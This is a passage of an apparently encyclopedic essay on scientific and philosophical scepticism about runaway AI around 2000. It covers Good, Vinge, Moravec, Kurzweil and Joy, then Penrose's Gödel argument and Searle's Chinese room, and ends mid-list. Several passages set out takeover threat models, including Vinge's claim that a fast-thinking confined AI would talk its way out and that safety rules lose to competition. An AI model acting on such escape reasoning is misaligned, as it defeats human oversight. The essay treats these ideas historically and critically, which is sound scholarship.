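# Scientific and Philosophical Scepticism about Runaway AI around the Year 2000

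## The runaway argument as it stood in 2000

In the 1990s a few American scientists and inventors forecast that machines would match human intelligence by about 2030, then improve themselves ever faster and escape human control. The British statistician I. J. Good had set out the core of this runaway scenario three decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The scenario reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* printed Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, accepted the forecast and asked researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies behind it.

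Many philosophers, physicists and computing researchers rejected the forecast, for reasons that had little in common. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, based his objection on a theorem of logic. The philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment, and his Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus cited the record of AI projects. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, pointed to the poor state of ordinary software. They attacked different parts of an argument that its advocates had built piece by piece over thirty-five years.

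### Computers and AI at the end of the 1990s

A computation is a step-by-step procedure that applies exact rules to symbols, so a machine can carry it out without judgement. The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can perform every such procedure, given the right program and enough memory and time. Modern computers are universal in this sense. If thinking is a computation, as the forecasters believed, a computer can think once someone has the right program and hardware fast enough to run it. In 1950 Turing proposed a way to recognise success, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

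Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the name more loosely for the growth of computing power per dollar, which is what the forecasters cared about. They measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers built rule-based AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules as explicit symbols and the program reasons from them. A neural network's behaviour comes from many numerical connection strengths rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts these strengths, example by example, until the outputs are right. By the late 1990s, various kinds of training were gaining ground. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the first good programs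 for reading printed text, at the end of the 1980s, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while the best programs a decade later learned everything from examples.

AI in 2000 had real but narrow abilities. People bought dictation software for their personal computers, and the US Post Office used handwriting recognisers to sort mail. A chess machine had beaten the world champion. In 1996 a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Experimental vehicles drove long distances, using a camera to follow the road. Moravec, who admired these vehicles, estimated that one van had about as much computing power as a housefly. Each of these programs did one job, and none could hold an open-ended conversation.

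### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The process driving it, in which each AI system designs a better one, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

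The argument is short and relies heavily on its definition. A machine that surpasses all human designers will, by definition, design something better than they could, but the definition doesn't settle how much better, or whether the next improvement will be as large or come as soon. Good was not alarmed. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", an unusual expectation when rule-based AI was on the rise.

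Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the claim new dates at a NASA-sponsored symposium when the century Good had named was nearly over. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also thought superhuman intelligence could arise without AI proper, for example through computer networks that "wake up" or links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman.

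Vinge expected a runaway by analogy with the step from natural selection to human thought. Natural selection solves problems by trying out solutions in the world, generation after generation. Humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would outpace humans by a comparable margin, and would use some of that speed to build their successors. He called this moment a singularity because he thought no one could forecast what would follow it.

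Vinge went further than Good on control. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the danger, the work would go on, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find some "helpful advice" that set them free. He also expected that rules of conduct strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour those rivals.

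Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, or if Penrose or Searle was, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Machines would then be very powerful, but none of them would be conscious.

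### The arithmetic of Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge had leaned on Moravec for his hardware estimate. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, refined it for his book *Robot* (1999), and Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a companion page to the book, goes through the steps. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Hence:

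1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This estimate assumes that a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much work as a cubic millimetre of retina, and that efficient programs exist for everything the brain does, as they do for finding edges. Neither assumption was known to be true. His estimate had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled estimating 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons rather than volume.

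To get a date, Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. It had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, and the doubling time was about one year when he wrote. He estimated that AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to run on, so they needed a 200,000-fold gain, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec said home computers would reach the required power before 2030.

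Moravec himself reported the obvious objection that after fifty years of work, machines had barely reached the level of insects, and that many veteran AI researchers thought "a few centuries" a more believable wait. He answered that the fifty years hardly counted, because between 1960 and 1990 AI budgets had shrunk as fast as computers in general had become more powerful. *Power and Presence* (1998) traces the decline from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, all of which delivered about 1 MIPS. On this view, AI's failures were to be expected because its programmers had only insect-level computing power.

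It is a good reply if hardware was the bottleneck. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's evidence was a series of vision tasks, in which 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to pick out objects in a jumble. The series does suggest that ability rises with computing power. But it stops at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and includes no tasks in language or planning, let alone in designing computers.

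Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, made the boldest forecast, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to the publisher's summary in his later book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicted there that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He assumed a hundred trillion connections, each making about 200 calculations a second, which gives a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy it by about 2020, several years before Moravec expected the same money to buy his smaller amount. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, computing power would have to double about every ten months for two decades to meet Kurzweil's date.

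Kurzweil thought it would, because of what he called the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a long essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that people expect change to continue at its recent pace, while technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time. He added that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so the rate of growth itself rises. He saw Moore's law as only the latest stretch of a curve that began with mechanical calculators, and he expected another technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits. His extrapolation therefore rests on a proposed mechanism, and most of the dispute over growth curves concerns whether that mechanism holds outside computer hardware.

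Both men relied on exponential growth to turn even a crude estimate of the hardware into a usable date. A 200-fold disagreement about the brain comes to fewer than eight doublings, and a factor of ten billion, the sort of gap Vinge had mentioned, comes to 33.

None of this supplies the software. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil conceded that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". He proposed to get it by copying the brain. According to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book, he expected scanners that could record an entire human brain to arrive between 2020 and 2025, and people to be transferring their minds to computers by the 2030s.

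### Joy's essay

Joy was sitting with Searle in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 when he met Kurzweil. Kurzweil said that humans would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious. Joy took home part of Kurzweil's manuscript and became increasingly uneasy. He had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and design three microprocessors, and until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to hit physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind. He now expected personal computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, a doubling every 18 months.

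Joy had never felt that he was designing anything intelligent, and he had spent twenty years failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, and he feared that a future full of powerful machines would probably go wrong. Lanier would treat similar experience as a reason to disbelieve the runaway argument.

The danger he described does not depend much on Good's explosion, because none of his examples requires a machine to redesign itself at an accelerating pace. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all copy themselves, so one could become many, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. A small group with the right knowledge might release such a replicator without a large factory or rare materials. He also quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, which Kurzweil had reprinted, in which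 people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. He took another example from Moravec's *Robot*, which compares humans with the marsupials of South America that died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant ending development of the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He saw no workable alternative, because he thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the treaty of 1972. He admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Governments had developed those weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing robotics and genetics for profit, and inspectors would have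 to intrude on business secrets and private life on an unprecedented scale. Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else get the technology first directly challenges the proposal, and Joy's essay does not fully answer it. Critics met Joy, Moravec and Kurzweil at a Stanford symposium that same April.

### Five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises. No single author defended all of them with equal care.

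1. A machine can in principle do what a human mind does.
2. Growing computing power will bring such a machine within decades.
3. Such a machine can improve its own design.
4. The gains compound instead of petering out.
5. Humans cannot stop or steer the result.

Moravec and Kurzweil offered most of their evidence for premise 2. Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity depend on premises 3 and 4, for which the support in 1993 was an analogy with evolution. Vinge asserted premise 5 outright. Joy accepted the dates but thought people still had a last chance to prove premise 5 false. The premises can also fail separately. Refuting premise 4 would rule out the intelligence explosion, but Moravec's robots could still displace people gradually, by being cheaper.

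Penrose attacked premise 1, arguing that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computation can reach. Dreyfus attacked premise 2 because he thought faster computers would not make rule-based AI work, and his doubts about rules also applied to premise 1. Lanier attacked premises 2 and 3, arguing that software does not improve the way hardware does. Computing researchers mostly disputed premises 2 and 4. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid disputed premise 5 in a reply to Joy.

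Searle is harder to place, because he denied that running a program is enough to give a machine understanding or consciousness, and none of the five premises mentions either. A machine with no inner life would still satisfy Good's definition if it outperformed every engineer. Vinge did write of computers that are "awake", and he listed Searle beside Penrose among the critics who, if they were right, might mean that the singularity never came. He was correct about Penrose, but the runaway could happen even if Searle was right about minds.

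## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a professor of mathematics at Oxford, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can match the understanding of a human mathematician. His argument in both books starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument works, no computer can do everything a human mind does, so premise 1 of the runaway argument is false and faster hardware will never make it true. Most logicians who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

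### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer could check any proof in the system and, given unlimited time, print every theorem. The textbook example is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

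Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can settle every question about whole numbers. He gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turned "this is a proof of that formula" into a relation between numbers that anyone can check by calculation. He then built a statement about numbers, the Gödel sentence G(F), which is true exactly when the system F contains no proof of it. If F proved G(F), it could also verify by calculation that a proof of G(F) exists. This would amount to proving that G(F) is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

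Anyone who knows that F is consistent can follow this reasoning and accept a truth that F cannot prove. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but by Gödel's second theorem a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The only advantage a person outside F has over it is therefore knowing that F is consistent.

Penrose preferred a version that goes back to Turing and deals with programs instead of proofs. Some computations never stop. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will run for ever if no such number exists. Suppose that a program A takes a program's number q and an input n, and stops only when it has established that program q runs for ever on input n. If we always give A the same number twice, it has in effect a single input, so it is itself one of the numbered programs, say number k. Running A on the pair (k, k) is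 then the same computation as running program k on input k. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it runs for ever, which would be false. A sound A therefore never stops on (k, k), so we can establish that program k runs for ever on input k, although A cannot.

Penrose used the name P-sentence for any statement that a particular computation never stops. G(F) is a P-sentence because it amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F will never find a particular one. He limited his argument to P-sentences because mathematicians of almost every philosophical school agree that each one is either true or false.

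### From the theorem to the mind

Others had already tried to get from Gödel's theorem to a conclusion about minds. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces the attempts to Ernest Nagel and James Newman in 1956 and to the Oxford philosopher John Lucas, who gave a talk on the subject in 1959. Penrose had met the theorem earlier still, in lectures he attended as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, his reply to nine reviews of *Shadows of the Mind* in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) recalled that until then he had more or less believed that the mind is a computer. The lectures convinced him that human understanding goes beyond computation. In outline he reasoned as follows:

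1. Suppose that a sound formal system F captures all the methods by which I can establish mathematical truths.
2. I can see that F is sound.
3. So I can see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So I can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Since any program that prints theorems is equivalent to a formal system, the conclusion would apply to every computer. The critics accept steps 3 and 4, which are Gödel's theorem, and mostly attack step 2.

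The Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, imagined the program of an idealised mathematician's brain printed out as a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We could leaf through it without being able to tell whether the program outputs only correct proofs. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to grasp as a whole and programs too long to write down. According to Putnam, he had overlooked the programs in between, and a program for a mind would most likely be one of these.

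The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar objection in more detail in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He pointed out that a computer simulation of a brain has no recognisable axioms or rules of inference. A result in logic guarantees that some set of axioms and rules generates the same statements, but one of those rules may be as complicated as a whole neural network. Penrose had argued that nobody could rely on rules he found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers replied that we need not find the rules dubious, because they are just too complex for us to judge. Discovering our own program with a brain scanner would not support Penrose's argument either, because we would then be using information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out establishing G(F) from F plus outside information.

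Penrose answered that critics who focused on the finished program had missed his point, because he was asking how such a program could come about. If researchers build a robot mathematician by training neural networks, or by letting programs compete and evolve, they know the procedure even if the result is hopelessly complicated. From the procedure they could in principle work out the formal system that contains everything the robot would ever assert with complete confidence. He thought natural selection was equally unlikely to have produced such a program. The program would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions never affected our ancestors' survival. He argued that evolution must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believed no computation can supply.

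Part of this reply is less convincing now. The engineers who train a large language model know every line of the training code, but this doesn't assure them that the model asserts only truths. Step 2 requires being able both to specify F and to see that F is sound, and the first ability doesn't guarantee the second. The evolutionary point also assumes that a general capacity cannot be computational, which is what Penrose set out to prove.

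Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, also found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He also listed several technical slips in Penrose's book, including a confusion between two notions of consistency. Penrose admitted the slips, and Feferman did not think that they alone ruined the case.

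### The new argument

Section 3.16 of *Shadows of the Mind* contains a different argument, which most of the reviewers missed. It does not ask anyone to inspect F and judge whether it is sound. The mathematician reasons from a supposition instead:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof available to me.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
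3. The larger system F′, which consists of F plus the assumption "I am F", is then sound as well.
4. So, on the supposition that I am F, I can see that G(F′) is true.
5. But F′ is supposed to cover everything I can see on that supposition, and by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove G(F′).
6. So I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

The size of the program no longer matters, because the mathematician infers the soundness of F from trust in his own reasoning. Chalmers said the argument avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He suspected the premise that seems least questionable, the mathematician's certainty that his own reasoning is sound. With help from a fellow reviewer, Daryl McCullough, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers.

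Their proof needs only a reasoner who can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and notice his own beliefs, and who is certain that those beliefs are consistent. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". The reasoner sees that if he believed S, he would believe both that he doesn't believe it and, because he notices his own beliefs, that he does. Since he is certain that his beliefs are consistent, he concludes that he doesn't believe S. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so he now believes S, and his certainty has made his beliefs inconsistent. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may well be sound but cannot know it with the unassailable certainty that the argument requires.

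Penrose thought this proved far too much, since the whole purpose of a mathematical proof is to make people believe its conclusion. He proposed limiting what the reasoner may assert. He considered a being that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. It can privately be certain that its assertions are true without contradiction, because the troublesome S is not a P-sentence and the being never has to assert or deny it. He said he had built the same restriction into section 3.16. He also stressed that he needed only to suppose "I am F", where Chalmers had written "I know that I am F". If he was right, we are not formal systems at all, whether or not anyone could find out which system we might be.

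Logicians have since tried to formalise the new argument. The Swedish logician Per Lindström judged it inconclusive in 2001. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro found that it seems to rely on an unrestricted notion of truth, one that applies to statements about truth itself. Such notions lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false", and Shapiro noted that the argument's premises would then be inconsistent. If one restricts the notion of truth in the usual ways, Penrose's reasoning either breaks down or needs further presuppositions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, likewise found that the argument requires unrestricted notions of both truth and provability. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation. It describes a theory of truth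 in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument, but rejects that argument as implausible because it exploits a pathological feature.

The specialists do not think Penrose's restriction to P-sentences saves his argument. It limits what the reasoner may assert, but the steps leading to those assertions still seem to rely on claims about the truth of the reasoner's own proofs. Penrose has not given up the argument, and he defended it again at a conference for Gödel's centenary in 2006.

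### Mathematicians make mistakes

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that the argument assumes a sound system captures a mathematician's reasoning, and that real mathematicians' reasoning is not sound. In *Penrose is Wrong*, McDermott (1995) gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, which mathematicians accepted until its mistake came to light in 1890.

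Penrose accepted that individuals make mistakes, but held that they can correct them because they have some grasp of an ideal standard of proof. He wanted to consider only "unassailable" conclusions, those that a mathematician would maintain after all due reflection. McDermott asked what this could mean in practice. Neither publication in a good journal nor a century without challenge can be the test, he argued, because journals contain errors older than that. He complained that Penrose wanted the notion to be both informal and guaranteed accurate. Penrose replied that he did want both, and argued that if no mechanical procedure can define what counts as unassailable, but mathematicians can still recognise it, then they are doing something non-mechanical.

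That reply works only if mathematicians do reliably recognise it, and Penrose offered little support for this beyond the claim that science would collapse if mathematics were fundamentally unsound. The claim is true of mathematics as a whole, but it does not guarantee the truth of every statement that some mathematician, or even all of them, would confidently assert.

Penrose tried to remove robots' errors by treating each mistake as the result of chance. He suggested simulating every possible robot in every possible environment and letting the robots vote. McDermott doubted that the robots would even be working on the same problems. Human mathematicians need colleagues, he argued, and some took up the subject because of a beloved third-grade teacher, so the simulation would have to include those people too. Eventually it would have to simulate whole universes, and someone would have to look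 for the mathematicians in them.

McDermott also explained how a machine can follow exact rules and still contradict itself. Any computer is a formal system in the sense that fixed rules lead from each internal state to the next, but the sentences it prints need not be theorems of any consistent system. He imagined a program that answers every input P with "P and not-P". Its internal states change consistently while it prints nonsense about the world. Gödel's theorem applies to a system's theorems and assumes they are consistent. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so it leaves no unprovable truth for a human to supply. A program that asserts falsehoods and later withdraws them isn't generating theorems in the required sense, and Putnam made the same point about programs that can revise their conclusions.

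*Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) treats this comically, in a dialogue where a robot presents Penrose with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that the sentence is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake. By the standard of the Gödel argument, the robot would then have an understanding that Penrose lacks. Penrose called the sentence a travesty of his argument, which concerned methods of proof common to all mathematicians, not one man's private beliefs. The dialogue also contains a real example of useful inconsistency. In the 1950s Herbert Gelernter wrote a program for proving geometry theorems that first tested each claim on a numerical diagram. Rounding errors made equal lines come out unequal, but the program still proved far more with these diagrams than it could have without them.

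Chalmers warned his fellow critics not to rely solely on human error. If mistakes were the only thing wrong with Penrose's argument, part of our ability in arithmetic would depend on our being unsound, and no sound system could ever duplicate it. He found this hard to believe. I. J. Good's machine would not have to be infallible either, and the runaway scenario requires only what McDermott expected, algorithms "just as good, and just as fallible" as human mathematicians.

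### What the theorem does establish

If your mathematical reasoning is a sound formal system, you cannot both know which system it is and prove by your own mathematical methods that it is sound. If you could, you would be able to prove the system's Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove. This conclusion is secure, but it leaves open the possibility that we are such systems and either cannot tell which system we are, or can tell but cannot prove that it is sound.

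In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human could solve, even in principle. He believed the first, but didn't think he could prove it until someone had dealt with the paradoxes about truth. Koellner supported this caution with a formal theory of proof and truth that contains, as far as he can tell, everything that defenders of the early arguments assumed. The theory proves Gödel's either/or statement, but results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that it cannot prove that the mind is not a machine. Koellner considers the arguments of Lucas and of Penrose's first book refuted, and attributes their failure to an oversight that Gödel had anticipated.

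### A quantum theory of the brain

*Shadows of the Mind* sorts opinions about computation and awareness into four viewpoints:

- **A.** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** A computer could simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not be aware.
- **C.** The brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that action properly.
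- **D.** No scientific account of any kind can explain awareness.

Moravec and McCarthy belong under A. Searle, whose thought experiment concerns a program that behaves as if it understood, belongs under B. Penrose put himself under C. Chalmers objected that the list mixes different questions, because one can hold that the brain's physics produces awareness and still doubt that physics will ever explain it. The distinction between B and C is the important one for the runaway argument, because under B a computer can do everything a person does, even if it has no awareness, while under C it cannot.

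Viewpoint C led Penrose into physics, because if no computation can reproduce what mathematicians do, their brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. In a summary of his 1989 book, Penrose looked for this process in the gap between quantum theory, which describes atoms, and the classical physics of larger objects. In quantum theory a particle can be in a combination of several states, called a superposition, but a measurement always finds only one. Physicists don't agree on how this change happens. Penrose suggested that gravity causes it. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two ways at once, and he argued that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself after a time one can estimate. Some unknown, non-computable law would then select the state that survives.

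The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Their protein units can switch between different forms. In the theory he and Penrose developed, units in thousands of neurons enter a joint superposition. When it collapses, the outcome adjusts the strengths of many connections between neurons at once.

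In 1996 Penrose acknowledged how little evidence there was. Nobody had observed superpositions of this kind in microtubules, and he agreed with one reviewer that it was extremely hard to see how they could survive there, let alone spread from one neuron to the next. A theoretical study had found that microtubules could process information if their units were arranged in a particular pattern, but other researchers reported that many, perhaps most, are arranged differently. Critics also pointed to colchicine, a gout medicine that breaks up microtubules but leaves patients fully conscious. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches the brain, and that most microtubules in neurons are stable enough to resist it. He and Hameroff had the same dispute with the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, and called their criticism misleading and in places factually wrong.

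The best-known attack came from the physicist Max Tegmark in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Superpositions break down when neighbouring particles disturb them, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that in a warm, wet brain this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule, while thinking takes at least milliseconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. Using the same method with their own assumptions about distances and electric charges, they got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, at least a hundred million times longer than his figure. They also conjectured that a gel around the microtubules might add another factor of a thousand, bringing the time to tens of milliseconds.

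Some recent experiments have encouraged supporters of the theory. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the animals took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The same year Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of light-absorbing molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect known as superradiance. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but this could be true for classical reasons. Penrose had discussed a theory that predicted a form of superradiance in microtubules, but wrote in 1996 that it might not be the kind of coherence he needed.

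Even showing that superpositions last a long time in the brain would not test Penrose's central claim. An ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, though very slowly, so a brain that was a quantum computer would still be computable. Penrose needs the collapse of superpositions to follow a non-computable law, and he conceded that his reasons for expecting one were far from conclusive. In a related theory that he considered very close to his own, gravity causes the collapse but the outcome is purely random. McDermott remarked that the physics gets all its plausibility from the Gödel argument, which he considered weak, so the physics has little plausibility left. Chalmers added that quantum events in microtubules are no better than computation at explaining why anyone has experiences.

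### If the argument were sound

Even if Penrose was right that human insight exceeds any formal system in principle, that alone would do little to weaken Good's argument for runaway AI. Gödel's theorem concerns what an idealised mathematician could establish given unlimited time. A machine could design better chips or write better programs than any human engineer without being able to prove its own Gödel sentence.

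Penrose went further, claiming that all intelligent behaviour involves the same understanding as mathematics, and that sensitive questioning would eventually reveal a computer's lack of it. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagined a robot mathematician slightly better than any human, which he noted was not extravagant by Moravec's standards. He introduced the robot only to derive a contradiction from it, and did not believe that a computer could even keep up the casual conversation he had written for it. On this view, computers will not take over, because they will never understand what they are doing, and Moravec's hardware projections are irrelevant.

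His view allows for artificial minds of another sort. Penrose thought the brain was a physical object that obeys laws science can discover. His argument doesn't rule out engineers building a device that uses those laws as the brain does, once physicists know them. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took him to be saying that people cannot construct artificial minds without new physics, which is much weaker than saying that they never will. A runaway would then require a revolution in physics, and nobody can predict when that will happen by extrapolating Moore's law. Joy's self-copying machines would be dangerous in the meantime, since they could replicate without understanding anything.

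### Machines that do mathematics

Penrose offered a test of his claim about behaviour. Two English chess experts, William Hartston and David Norwood, had composed a set of problems, some easy for people and hard for computers, the others the reverse. The results separated people from machines almost completely, and Penrose took the problems that favoured people as evidence of understanding. He expected mathematics to show the difference even better. Feferman expected the same, without relying on Gödel's theorem. He wrote that mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration for which there are no general rules, and that machines cannot share the understanding this requires.

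Neither expectation has held up well. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. That was enough for a gold medal. The models had to write full proofs, so a lucky final answer would not have earned the marks. The competition's own graders marked DeepMind's proofs. However, Olympiad problems have known solutions, and solving them is still some way from doing research.

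Penrose argued in 1996 that a computer with a stored list of correct answers proves nothing, because whoever compiled the list had to understand the questions. A defender could say the same of language models, since they learn from an enormous number of human proofs and the understanding came from people. This argument would be harder to extend to results that no human had found. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can check such a result by doing the algebra. Other AI systems write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

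None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem. Whatever Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove, so no number of correct proofs would show that a machine can do everything an ideal mathematician could, though they could show that it does much of what real mathematicians do. Putnam described a program that nobody can survey and that sometimes gets things wrong, and a large language model fits that description fairly well. Penrose had allowed for human mathematicians making mistakes and correcting them, and a model does much the same when it submits draft proofs to Lean and revises those that fail.

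## Searle's thought experiment on understanding

Penrose denied that a computer could do everything a person does, but John Searle was willing to assume that it could, and argued that it would still understand nothing. Searle, who died in 2025, published the argument in 1980 and was still using it decades later, against Kurzweil in 1999 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works, but its bearing on runaway AI depends mostly on how much Searle conceded about what computers could do.

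### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. The programmers supplied "scripts" describing what usually happens in a situation such as a restaurant meal, and the programs used them to fill in what a story left out. For example, if a man in a story orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, such a program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Some AI researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

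Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. People outside push Chinese symbols under the door. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and pushes other symbols back out. He doesn't know that the people outside are asking questions, but if the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

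Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection to using programs as tools for studying the mind. He also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine that does.

Searle later stated the argument as three premises and a conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. In slightly simpler words:

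1. Programs are purely formal. They deal with symbols according to their shape, or syntax.
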